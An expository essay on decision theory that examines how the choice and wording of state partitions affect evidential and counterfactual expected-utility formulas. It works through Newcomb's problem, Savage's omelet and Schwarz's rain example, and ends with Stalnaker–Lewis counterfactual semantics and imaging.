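# Counterfactuals and the agent's own partition in decision theory

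## What does a partition do in decision theory?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it doesn't know everything the result depends on. The usual answer is to rank acts by expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent lists the cases that might obtain, judges how good the act's result would be in each, weights each value by the probability of the case, and adds up the weighted values. Philosophers call this list of cases a partition. An agent's partition is nearly always coarse, because people distinguish far fewer possibilities than there are.

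Two schools disagree about how to weight the cases. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each case by the probability that the agent assigns to it on the evidence that it performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would bring about, and several versions express this in counterfactuals of the form "if I did A, S would hold", where S is a case in the partition. Should the partition be the agent's own rough one, or a finer one that the agent may not have the concepts for? No single debate is devoted to this question, and the relevant arguments are spread across work on the choice of states, the meaning of conditionals, causal dependence and determinism.

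### A student's evening

A student has an exam tomorrow and can study tonight or go to a party. These two options are her acts, and passing and failing are the states. An act and a state together give an outcome, such as going to the party and passing. Her credence in a proposition, written P, is her degree of belief in it, a number between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Utility measures how much she wants an outcome. Suppose her credence in passing is 0.9 given that she studies and 0.3 given that she goes to the party. Suppose also that passing adds 8 to an outcome's utility, going to the party adds 2, and nothing else matters to her.

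| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 0 |
| Party | 10 | 2 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who reasons badly about such a choice. He thinks studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. Not studying, the lower row of the table, does beat studying by 2 in both columns. But studying makes passing more probable, which a column-by-column comparison leaves out.

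Passing and failing form a partition, which is a set of propositions exactly one of which is true at each possible world. A possible world is a complete way for things to be. The members of a partition are its cells. One partition is coarser than another, and the other finer, if each cell of the coarser one is a union of cells of the finer one. Pass and fail are coarser than the grades A, B, C and fail, which are coarser than the marks from 0 to 100. For many pairs of partitions, neither is coarser than the other, as with pass and fail compared with rain and no rain.

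An agent can weigh only the differences that her partition distinguishes. If the student cared about her grade, "study and pass" would have no single utility, because the cell would contain A's and C's that she values differently. She could use an average, but the right average may depend on whether she studies or goes to the party, since students who pass after a night out mostly get C's. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* therefore requires that each state, combined with each act, determine everything the agent cares about. A partition can meet this requirement and still be very coarse, as the student's is if she cares only about passing and the party.

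### Small worlds and the grand world

The vocabulary of states and acts comes largely from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954). *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu 2018) describes his framework as a set of states, a set of consequences, and acts, which Savage treats as functions that assign a consequence to each state. In Savage's own example, a cook is making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, possibly rotten, lies on the table. The cook can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first to check it. Describing this choice takes only two states, one where the sixth egg is good and one where it is rotten. If the cook breaks a rotten egg into the bowl, there is no omelet and the five good eggs are lost.

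The problem leaves out how many people are coming to dinner and whether the pan is clean. Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world, and contrasted it with the grand world, whose states keep every distinction that a full description would make. Each state of the small world is therefore one cell of a coarse partition of the grand world. For example, "rotten" covers an enormous number of fully specific situations in which the egg is bad.

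Savage did not think that his theory applied at every scale. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains his distinction using two proverbs he quoted: in a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world there are some bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world. Glenn Shafer's *Savage Revisited* (1986) goes further, describing small worlds as frameworks that people construct in order to make judgments of probability and utility at all. Shafer treats an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may or may not be good.

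The grand world has too many states for anyone to work with. An exam of forty questions, each marked right or wrong, has 2⁴⁰ possible patterns of answers, about 1.1 trillion, and one evening differs from another in far more than forty ways. Much of this detail would make no difference to the agent's choice even if she had it. The agent also lacks the concepts to draw some distinctions. A student who has never heard that examiners rescale marks has no credence about whether they will rescale hers. Savage gave his idealized agent unlimited deductive capacities, as Gaifman and Liu point out, but an agent with those capacities could still be unaware that rescaling exists. A partition can thus be coarse because the agent ignores distinctions she could draw or because she is unable to draw them, and an argument that her coarse cells are good enough in one case need not apply to the other.

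### How to weight the cells

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the cells of a partition, and U(A & Sᵢ) the utility of doing A when Sᵢ holds. Savage's formula weights each cell by the agent's plain credence in it:

SEU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ) · U(A & Sᵢ)

With pass and fail as the cells, P(pass) is the same in both rows, so the party's expected utility is exactly 2 higher whatever the value of P(pass). The formula reproduces the bad reasoning about wasted effort. It works only when the states are independent of the acts, and EDT and CDT require different kinds of independence.

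Richard Jeffrey let the weights vary with the act instead. His rule, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), is the standard formula of EDT:

EEU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(A & Sᵢ)

Here P(S | A) is the credence in S conditional on A, or P(S & A) divided by P(A). Jeffrey's later chapter *Decision* describes the idea as an account of preference as conditional expected utility. For the student, the conditional expected utility is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2 for studying and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 for the party, so she should study. This is surely right if studying is what makes the difference.

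The counterfactual formula goes back to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in May 1972, later printed as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). Write A □→ S for the proposition that if A were performed, S would hold. In the notation used here the proposal is:

CEU(A) = Σᵢ P(A □→ Sᵢ) · U(A & Sᵢ)

Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published Stalnaker's idea in 1978, using it to distinguish CDT from EDT. Stalnaker preferred P(A □→ S) to P(S | A) because he thought deliberation compares what will happen if the agent does one thing with what would happen if the agent did another. An act can be evidence for a desirable state without contributing to it, and only "an ostrich" would count that as a reason to act.

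If the figures 0.9 and 0.3 reflect only what studying does for the student, her credence that she would pass if she studied is also 0.9, her credence that she would pass if she went out is also 0.3, and the two formulas agree. But the figures may partly reflect what sort of student studies. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is diligent or idle. Diligent students always study the night before and pass with probability 0.9; had they gone out, the probability would have been 0.8. Idle students always go out and pass with probability 0.3; had they studied, it would have been 0.6. Her conditional credences are still 0.9 and 0.3, but her credence that she would pass if she studied is now ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.75, and her credence that she would pass if she went out is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.55. With a pass worth 8 and the party 2, studying is better only if it raises the weight on passing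 by more than 0.25. The increase is 0.6 in Jeffrey's formula but only 0.2 in the counterfactual formula, where the party therefore comes out ahead, by 6.4 to 6. Stalnaker had such mixtures in mind when he wrote that the probabilistic dependence of a state on an act may have a causal and a non-causal part, and that the two can reinforce each other or cancel out.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case of disagreement in 1969 and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already predicted the choice, and the opaque box holds the million if the prediction was that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if the prediction was that the agent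 would take both. The agent knows all this and wants only money.

| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the agent be 95 per cent confident that the prediction is correct, as *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* does in its version with pounds, and let utility equal money. Jeffrey's formula then gives:

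EEU(one box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

EEU(both boxes) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

For the counterfactual formula, let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. The choice has no influence on what the predictor did earlier, so the million would be there if the agent took one box just in case it is there, and likewise if the agent took both. Both counterfactuals have probability p:

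CEU(one box) = 1,000,000p

CEU(both boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of p. The two calculations use the same cells and utilities and differ only in the weights.

The dispute is still unsettled after fifty years. One-boxers point out that people who take one box almost always end up rich. Two-boxers answer that the box was already full when those people chose, and that a friend who could see inside would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw. *Decision and Tenable Conditionals* (Fusco 2024) quotes a passage in which Lewis traces the split to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers rely on indicatives ("if I take one box I will be a millionaire"), while two-boxers such as Lewis rely on counterfactuals about how much poorer they would be if they had left the thousand behind. An indicative and the matching counterfactual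 can differ without contradiction. Stalnaker noted that a rational two-boxer should bet, once she has chosen, that the million is not there. If she had taken one box, it would have been rational to bet that the million was there, but her choice would have changed only the fair odds, not the contents of the box.

The CDT verdict depends on reading the counterfactual with the past held fixed. Ordinary English also allows readings on which the past would have been different. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep, who can truly say that if he had got up at six he would have gone to bed at ten. On this backtracking reading, "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" is also true, and the case for taking both boxes fails. The paper allows that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate the reading they need. That seems fair, though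 it makes □→ partly a term of art, whose meaning the theorist has to fix.

### When is a counterfactual true?

Four years before his letter, Stalnaker had given conditionals a semantics. *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) starts from a suggestion of Frank Ramsey's about how to decide whether one believes a conditional: add the antecedent to your beliefs, adjust the rest as little as consistency requires, and see whether the consequent is then among them. Stalnaker turned this test for belief into a condition for truth by putting a possible world in place of the adjusted beliefs. A selection function takes a proposition A and a world w and returns one world where A is true and which otherwise differs minimally from w. "If A, then S" is true at w just in case S is true at the selected world. If A is already true at w, the function returns w itself. (Where A is impossible, every conditional that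 begins with it counts as true.)

The formal theory leaves open which differences count as minimal. Stalnaker called this the pragmatic problem of counterfactuals and did not expect semantic rules to solve it.

Lewis's 1973 account drops the assumption that there is always one nearest world. Several worlds may tie for nearest, or there may be ever nearer ones without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a counterfactual is true on his account if and only if, as worlds where the antecedent holds get closer to the actual one, there is a point beyond which the consequent holds in all of them. Where there is a single nearest world, Lewis and Stalnaker agree.

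Where there is a tie, they can disagree over conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and S, either A □→ S or A □→ not-S is true. Stalnaker's semantics guarantees it, because the one selected world is either an S-world or it is not. He also had linguistic evidence for it. To contradict "if Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess", people say that if Kennedy were alive we would so be in it, which keeps the antecedent and denies the consequent. The principle matters for the counterfactual formula because the weights in an average must add up to 1. Given any partition, the selected world lies in exactly one cell, so exactly one of A □→ S₁, …, A □→ Sₙ is true at each world, and the agent's credences in them add up to 1.

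Suppose nobody tosses a certain fair coin. A world where it is tossed and lands heads seems no nearer to ours than one where it is tossed and lands tails. On Lewis's condition, "it would have landed heads if tossed" and "it would have landed tails if tossed" are then both false. Conditional excluded middle therefore fails, and the weights in the formula need not sum to 1. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 on heads. Whoever takes it loses $99 or $100. But if "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false at every world, the agent's credence in each is 0, and the formula values the bet at 0, no worse than refusing it.

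Defenders of conditional excluded middle can say that it is indeterminate which world is nearest, and that a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of breaking the tie. Each way selects either a heads-world or a tails-world, so the disjunction of counterfactuals "it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is true even though neither disjunct is. Gallow observes that this preserves conditional excluded middle but not the formula, which requires a particular counterfactual to be true at each world. Lewis reformulated CDT using dependency hypotheses, which are propositions about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. These can specify the chance of heads even when there is no fact about whether the coin would have landed heads.

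The trouble with the coin also depends on the cells. It may be false that the coin would have landed heads and false that it would have landed tails, although on Lewis's account it is true that it would have landed one way or the other. If we merge heads and tails into the single cell "it lands", the tie no longer matters. The student's exam raises a similar problem. If chance plays a part in which questions come up, "if I studied, I would pass" may have no truth value that could justify her credence of 0.9, although "if I studied, I would get some mark or other" avoids this problem.

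Stalnaker's letter requires only that the propositions be exclusive and exhaustive and that they characterize the possible outcomes of the action. "Pass" and "fail" meet this requirement, as do a hundred and one possible marks, or cells so fine that each is a single possible world. A theorist evaluating the student's choice might use any of these partitions, including some that the student could not describe. This leaves open which cells A □→ S should be defined over, and whether they should be the student's or the theorist's.

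## When does the choice or wording of states change the recommended act?

An agent has to divide the possible states into cells before she can calculate which act is best. With some formulas, the recommended act depends on how the states are divided, as it does in Newcomb's problem, so it matters whether she uses her own cells or a theorist's.

### Two tables for one problem

Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, set out Newcomb's problem in two tables, with a predictor who has been right 90 per cent of the time. The first table has the usual columns, "predicted one box" and "predicted two boxes". The second sorts the same possibilities by whether the prediction is right.

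| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

On the first table, Savage's formula favors taking both boxes by $1,000 at any credence, because the lower row is better by that amount in each column. On the second table neither row is better throughout, so the credences matter. With P(right) = 0.9:

SEU(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

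SEU(both boxes) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

The two tables describe the same agent, boxes and money, but they lead to opposite recommendations. On the second table, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever P(right) is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance.

Like the student's bad argument against studying, Savage's formula compares the acts only within each cell, so it leaves out any effect an act might have on which cell the agent is in. The omission does no harm in the first table, because the choice doesn't influence the prediction. In the second table, switching acts also switches columns. If the predictor predicted one box, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong.

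The second table gives the same two totals that Schmidtz and Wright get from Jeffrey's formula on the first table. This match with the one-boxer's reasoning depends on the agent being 90 per cent confident of a right prediction given either act, and a good record doesn't guarantee that. (Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with a related warning about how to read the predictor's record.) Suppose the agent knows that the predictor writes "two boxes" for everybody, and she is 90 per cent sure that she will take both. Her credence that the prediction is right is again 0.9, so Savage's formula on the second table still gives 900,000 for taking only the opaque box, even though she knows that box is empty. Neither one-boxers nor two-boxers would endorse that advice.

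Other partitions make the formula useless rather than misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Lewis's observation that Savage's formula gives every act the same value if each state is a set of equally good worlds. For a student who cares only about passing, with a pass worth 8 and a fail worth 0, "pass" and "fail" are such states. Studying and going out both score 8 × P(pass), however much studying would help, because the formula compares acts only within each state and she cares only about which state she ends up in.

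As in Newcomb's problem, the choice of states can change the recommended act in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two people separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. If the states are "my partner cooperates" and "my partner defects", defecting is better in each state, even though both players would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Schmidtz and Wright redraw the table with the states "my partner plays like me" and "my partner plays unlike me". Cooperating then has the higher expected utility for a player who is confident enough of the first state.

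Schmidtz and Wright's smoking example is closer to an ordinary decision. Let K be the pleasure of smoking and M the value of avoiding cancer. If the states are "you get cancer" and "you don't", smoking is better by K in both, and Savage's formula recommends it even to someone certain that smoking causes cancer. Schmidtz and Wright also try the states "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking doesn't cause cancer". In their simplified table, a non-smoker gets M in both states, while a smoker gets K in the first and M + K in the second. If q is the agent's credence that smoking causes cancer, the formula now recommends smoking only if K is greater than qM. The agent reaches this sensible comparison by choosing states that her smoking doesn't affect.

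Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, reports Jeffrey's worry that agents might face problems in which they couldn't identify any states independent of their acts. Jeffrey's example is a nation deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will do as it does. Disarming is better given war (−50 against −100) and given peace (50 against 0). But a believer in deterrence thinks the chance of war is 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms. Savage's formula with the states "war" and "peace" favors disarming by 50, whatever the credences. Jeffrey's formula gives −10 for arming and −30 for disarming, so it favors arming. The believer in deterrence could look for states that are independent of the acts, but may have thought about the matter only in terms of war and peace.

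### Why Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer on every partition

Jeffrey's formula gives an act the same value however the agent divides up the states, so the agent doesn't need to find a special set of them. In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) calls this property partition invariance and counts it among the main reasons for keeping Jeffrey's theory, even though he is a causal decision theorist.

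The proof is short. Let w range over possible worlds, or over the finest cells that the agent distinguishes. For Jeffrey the utility of any proposition X is an average over the w's, weighted by their probability given X:

U(X) = Σ_w P(w | X) · U(w)

The same rule applies to the conjunction of X with a cell Eᵢ, so U(X & Eᵢ) is the sum of P(w | X & Eᵢ) · U(w). Now calculate the utility of X by way of the cells:

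Σᵢ P(Eᵢ | X) · U(X & Eᵢ) = Σᵢ Σ_w P(Eᵢ | X) · P(w | X & Eᵢ) · U(w)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(Eᵢ | X) · P(w | X & Eᵢ) equals P(w & Eᵢ | X). This is P(w | X) if w lies in Eᵢ, and 0 if it doesn't. Each w lies in exactly one cell, so the double sum collapses into Σ_w P(w | X) · U(w), which is U(X). The cells have dropped out. (Joyce's paper appears to print the weight the wrong way round, as the probability of X given Eᵢ. Such weights need not add up to 1, and the basic equation earlier in the paper has the right order.)

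If the agent's credence in a right prediction is 0.9 given either act, Jeffrey's formula on the right/wrong table again gives $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. If the predictor writes "two boxes" for everybody, P(right | one box) is 0 and P(right | both boxes) is 1, so the totals are $0 and $1,000, and the agent takes both boxes.

The proof relies on a condition that is easy to overlook: U(X & Eᵢ) must be the correctly weighted average of the values of the outcomes that the cell leaves open. Suppose that the earlier student, for whom a pass is worth 8 and the party 2, really values an A at 10 and a C at 6. If half of her passes after studying would be A's, "study and pass" is worth 8. If only a quarter of her passes after a party would be A's, "party and pass" is worth 7 for the grade and 2 for the party, or 9. With 9 in the table, the coarse calculation for the party gives 0.3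 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1, the same as a calculation by grades. If she had valued every pass at 8 and so entered 10, she would have got 4.4, an error that the proof does not correct.

### Counterfactual weights

The formula with counterfactuals also copes with both Newcomb tables. Let p be the agent's credence that the predictor predicted one box. As before, taking both boxes beats taking one by $1,000 when the states are the two predictions. With the states "right" and "wrong", the agent has to ask what would be true of the prediction if she took one box. It would be right if the predictor predicted one box, which has probability p, and wrong otherwise. If she took both boxes, it would be right with probability 1 − p and wrong with probability p. So:

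CEU(one box) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p

CEU(both boxes) = (1 − p) × 1,000 + p × 1,001,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both is again better by $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia works through the same case and reaches the correct verdict, but the last line of its calculation has $1,000,000 where the payoff should be $1,001,000. As written, that line would make the advantage $1,000 × (1 − p), which is zero when the agent is sure that the million is there.

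The calculation no longer uses the figure of 0.9. An agent who is nearly sure that she will take both boxes may be 90 per cent confident that the prediction is right, but only about 10 per cent confident that it would be right if she took only one box.

This agreement between the two tables doesn't make the counterfactual formula partition invariant. In both tables, the act and state together determine exactly how much money the agent gets. Suppose the states are instead "it is raining in Paris" and "it isn't raining in Paris", which don't determine the payoff. Neither act would change the weather, so the weights are the agent's plain credences in rain and no rain. If we calculate the utility of each act and state with Jeffrey's average, as is natural for the utility of a conjunction, taking one box has a utility of $900,000 in either state, because it is strong evidence of the million. Taking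 both boxes has a utility of $101,000 in either state. The counterfactual formula now recommends taking one box, because the utilities depend on the evidence that the weights were supposed to leave out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia, drawing on work by Paul Weirich, says invariance fails because of this use of the utility of a conjunction of act and state. Weirich, Jordan Howard Sobel and Joyce have each proposed a causal formula that avoids the failure by changing how such utilities are set.

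The original proposal, in Stalnaker's letter, has a different weakness. It multiplies the probability of A □→ S by the utility of S alone, not by the utility of A and S together, so each cell has to fix the value of the result whatever the act. "The prediction is right" doesn't do this, since a right prediction goes with a million dollars on one act and a thousand on the other. Cells that specify how much money the agent ends up with are ideal. But these cells are sets of equally good worlds, and on that partition Savage's formula gives every act the same value. So whether a partition is adequate, meaning that a formula ranks the acts on it as it would on the finest relevant description, depends on the formula as well as on the problem.

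One contributor to an online discussion, *Decision theory and partition dependence*, doubts that counterfactual weights offer any advantage. To apply Savage's formula causally, we have to identify facts the act doesn't affect and use them as states. To apply the counterfactual formula, we need a probability for each A □→ S, and the contributor suspects that assigning these probabilities amounts to identifying the same facts, which would make the difference "cosmetic". The suspicion is partly right. Working out the weights on the right/wrong table requires knowing that the prediction came before the choice and that the choice doesn't affect it, and anyone who knows that could have used the predictions as states. But the counterfactual formula has a practical advantage for an agent who happens to think in terms of right and wrong predictions. She can keep those states and put what she knows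 about causes into the weights, as long as the states and acts together determine what she gets.

### Does a small world need an invariant formula?

Joyce thinks that every reasonable theory of rational choice must be partition invariant. Joyce argues that Savage's formula is sure to give correct values only in a grand world, where the state and the act together resolve everything the agent cares about. Real-life decisions are small-world decisions, which leave some of this open, and only a partition-invariant theory can be applied to them.

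Savage worried about whether an agent can foresee enough to apply his theory at all, while Joyce worries about whether the formula gives the right numbers when applied to a rough description. So although Joyce's view looks like the reverse of Savage's view that the theory is valid only in a small world, they could both be right. Savage's formula would then be safe only in small worlds that leave out nothing important. Savage's own illustration, the omelet, is certainly a small world, and Jeffrey notes in *Savage's Omelet* that it is the only example Savage uses in the book.

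A small-world description can leave out a detail that decides which act is best. The slides *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* give a version of the omelet example in which the last egg is good with probability 0.8. Breaking it into the same bowl as the others is worth 5 if it is good and −1 if it is rotten. Using a new bowl is worth 4 if the egg is good and 3 if it is rotten, because there is another dish to wash. Both acts have an expected value of 3.8. The slides list things this table leaves out, including the worry that the detergent is about to run out. Suppose the cook gives that a chance of one in ten, whatever the state of the egg, and that the extra dish would then lower the value of using a new bowl by one unit. The expected value of using a new bowl drops to 3.7, so the cook should use the same bowl.

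If the egg is as likely to be rotten as good, using the same bowl is worth 2 and using a new bowl is worth 3.5. The detergent lowers the new bowl's value by 0.1, which doesn't change the ranking. To trust the two-state table, the cook only has to judge that the details left out don't add up to an expected difference of 1.5 between the acts. People routinely make such judgments without consulting a grand world. Savage's formula gives the right ranking here on the cook's own partition, even though it isn't invariant across partitions.

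Joyce's claim that only an invariant theory can be applied to small worlds therefore seems too strong. An agent can choose well with an adequate partition, as long as she has some reason to think it is adequate. In Newcomb's problem, for example, she can see that the prediction is already made and that, together with her choice, it settles how much she gets. This is enough for her to see that the possible predictions are adequate states for Savage's formula.

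Joyce could reply that people can misjudge whether a partition is adequate, while an invariant formula needs no such judgment. But the student who wrote 10 instead of 9 was using an invariant formula. Invariance guarantees that her coarse and fine calculations agree if her coarse utilities already average correctly over the finer cells, and checking that they do is much like checking that a partition is adequate. If she has never heard of rescaled marks, she can't have included them in her average, so neither kind of formula protects her from possibilities she is unaware of.

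A different argument for invariance seems to me more persuasive than the practical one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that if different accurate tables give different acts the highest expected utility, an act isn't the solution just because it has the highest expected utility on one of them, since "[t]oo many acts have the same credential." We then need a rule for which tables count, and that rule explains much of why an act is the solution.

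Those who settle for adequate partitions already assume that the correct ranking of acts doesn't depend on the partition, since an adequate partition is one that ranks the acts as the finest relevant description would. They don't need a formula that gives this ranking for every partition. Joyce cites Lewis and Sobel as people who may accept a formula that isn't partition-invariant. Lewis admits only dependency hypotheses as states. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, which adopts his framework, treats these hypotheses as causally independent of the choice and uses them to separate legitimate from illegitimate ways of describing a problem.

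### The same states in other words

In the 2009 blog post *An argument against some causal decision theories*, Schwarz argues that the counterfactual formula can recommend a different act even when the cells stay the same and only their description changes.

You would like a walk, but only if it's dry, and it is raining heavily. A walk in the dry is worth 5 to you, a walk in the rain −5, staying in while it rains 1, and staying in while it's dry 0. With the states "rain" and "no rain", and near certainty of rain, walking scores about −5 and staying in about 1. Schwarz then describes the two states in a more roundabout way:

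- S₁: it rains, and it is not the case that you go for a walk if and only if you don't actually go for a walk.
- S₂: either it doesn't rain, or you go for a walk if and only if you don't actually go for a walk.

The odd clause about walking is false whether you walk or stay in, because whichever you do is what you actually do. So S₁ is true exactly when it rains and S₂ exactly when it doesn't, and Schwarz gives "walk and S₂" a utility of 5, the same as a walk in the dry.

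Inside a counterfactual, however, "actually" still refers to the real world and not to the imagined one. (Compare "if more people had come than actually came, we would have run out of chairs".) Suppose you are in fact going to stay in. In the nearest world where you walk, you walk there although you don't actually walk, so the odd clause is true there. That is enough to make S₂ true there, even in pouring rain. Hence "if you went for a walk, S₂ would hold" is true whenever you actually stay in. If your credence in going is 1/5, your credence in that counterfactual is at least 4/5, and:

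CEU(walk) ≥ 1/5 × (−5) + 4/5 × 5 = 3

Staying in is worth 0 or 1 depending on the state, so it scores at most 1. The formula sends you out into the rain. (In the calculation, the post swaps the two utilities for staying in. Since both lie between 0 and 1, the verdict stands.)

Schwarz considers a solution that would leave you undecided about walking in heavy rain, which you shouldn't be when you want to walk only if it's dry. As you become more inclined to walk, your credence that you will actually stay in falls, which weakens the case for walking. You would reach a balance at a probability of walking slightly below one half. If rain is certain and the utilities are as first stated, that probability is 4/9, and both acts score 5/9.

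One reply to Schwarz is that his calculation multiplies the probability of one proposition by the utility of another. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* assumes that propositions are sets of possible worlds, and it defines counterfactual supposition over propositions. If you are really going to stay in, S₂ holds in every world where it is dry and every world where you walk, wet or dry. The weight of 4/5 comes from this large set, but the utility of 5 comes from a smaller one, the worlds where you walk and it is dry. If we use the larger set for both, "walk and S₂" includes walking in the rain, which is nearly certain to be what you would get, so its utility is close to −5 and the recommended act is to stay in. This reply is better than forbidding "actually" in descriptions of states, because Schwarz could just as well use another phrase, such as "you do something other than what you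 are in fact going to do".

This reply seems right as a defense of the formula, but it restricts what can serve as a state. Two descriptions must be true in the same circumstances, as far as the agent can tell by reasoning, and must also pick out the same worlds when she imagines acting otherwise. She can't be sure which worlds Schwarz's sentences pick out, because that depends on what she is going to do.

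Schwarz suspected that the point was too obvious to be new, and asked whether anyone knew of an earlier version. The post drew no comments, and the example doesn't seem to have entered the published literature. The argument was aimed only at versions of CDT that put the states inside counterfactuals. Rewording the states doesn't affect a formula like Lewis's, which weights each state by the agent's plain credence, because S₂ and "no rain" have the same credence. A later post on the same blog, *Why would you do that?*, is still about how CDT should be spelled out, and its loose statement of the theory averages over worlds instead of described states. Sobel's formula, as presented in Schwarz's *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, also sums over whole worlds. Using worlds removes the problem of wording for a theorist who has them to work with, but an agent with a coarse partition has only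 her descriptions. For the counterfactual formula to work, each description has to pick out a definite set of worlds, including worlds where she does something else.

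## What does a counterfactual mean when the agent's states are coarse?

Even if each of the agent's descriptions picks out a definite set of worlds, "if I did A, S would hold" can mean two different things when S is one of her cells. On a world-by-world reading, the counterfactual is true or false at each possible world. We go from a world to the nearest world where she does A, as in Stalnaker's semantics, and only then ask which of her cells that world lies in. On a cell-by-cell reading, her cells take the place of worlds. We go from the cell she is in to the nearest cell where she does A, and we never look inside a cell. (These labels are not standard terms.)

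### A button and a lamp

A made-up example shows how much the two readings can differ. Pressing a button lights a lamp if a hidden circuit is intact, and otherwise the lamp stays dark. The circuit is intact with probability 0.7. The agent presses the button with probability 0.5, whether or not the circuit is intact. She distinguishes only whether she presses the button and whether the lamp is lit.

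| World | Probability | Agent's cell | Lamp if she pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed, circuit intact | 0.35 | Pressed, lit | Lit |
| Pressed, circuit broken | 0.15 | Pressed, dark | Dark |
| Not pressed, circuit intact | 0.35 | Not pressed, dark | Lit |
| Not pressed, circuit broken | 0.15 | Not pressed, dark | Dark |

Pressing doesn't affect the circuit, so the nearest world where she presses has the same circuit as the world we start from. If we evaluate "if I pressed, the lamp would light" at each world, it is therefore true wherever the circuit is intact, and its probability is 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7.

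But this proposition is not a union of the agent's cells, because it is true in only some of the "not pressed, dark" worlds. Her credences in the cells, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.5, don't determine the counterfactual's probability. It could be anything from 0.35 to 0.85, depending on how much of the 0.5 belongs to worlds with an intact circuit.

To evaluate the counterfactual cell by cell, we have to decide which pressed cell is nearest to "not pressed, dark", and neither choice gives a probability of 0.7. If the nearest is "pressed, dark", the counterfactual is true only in "pressed, lit" and has a probability of 0.35. If the nearest is "pressed, lit", the counterfactual is also true in "not pressed, dark", which adds 0.5 and makes the probability 0.85.

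The difference can change what she should do. Suppose light is worth 10 to her, pressing the button subtracts 6, and leaving it alone is worth 0. At 0.7, pressing is worth 7 − 6 = 1, so she should press. At 0.35, it is worth −2.5, so she shouldn't. If pressing subtracts 8 instead, she should leave the button alone, but using 0.85 would wrongly lead her to press.

Lewis's account of nearness doesn't help us choose between the cells. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, quotes the priorities that Lewis set out in 1979 for counterfactuals that hold the past fixed. They are, in order, to avoid big violations of the laws of nature, to keep as large a region as possible exactly as it is in the actual world, and to avoid even small violations. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing. If the circuit is intact, these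 priorities favor a world where the wiring is the same, she presses, and the lamp lights as the laws require. But the agent's cells include no wiring or laws, so we can compare them only by whether the lamp is lit. On that basis "pressed, dark" is nearer, but only by the kind of resemblance that Lewis ranked last.

### Moving probability to the nearest world

We can also do the world-by-world calculation by moving probability around, a method that philosophers call imaging. To image on an act A, take the probability of each world where the agent doesn't do A and move it to the nearest world where she does. Worlds where she does A keep what they have. If w_A is the nearest A-world to w, the probability of S after imaging is:

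P_A(S) = the sum of P(w) over all worlds w such that w_A is in S

In the lamp example, a probability of 0.35 moves from "not pressed, circuit intact" to "pressed, circuit intact", and 0.15 moves from "not pressed, circuit broken" to "pressed, circuit broken". The lamp is then lit with probability 0.7. This must match the earlier figure because the worlds in the sum are exactly those where A □→ S is true on Stalnaker's semantics, so P_A(S) = P(A □→ S).

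Lewis's *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* also argues in the other direction. It starts with a conditional whose probability always equals the probability of its consequent after a revision on its antecedent. When an "opinionated" probability function puts all its probability on a single world, the revision leads from that world to another one. The conditional is then a Stalnaker conditional for this way of moving between worlds.

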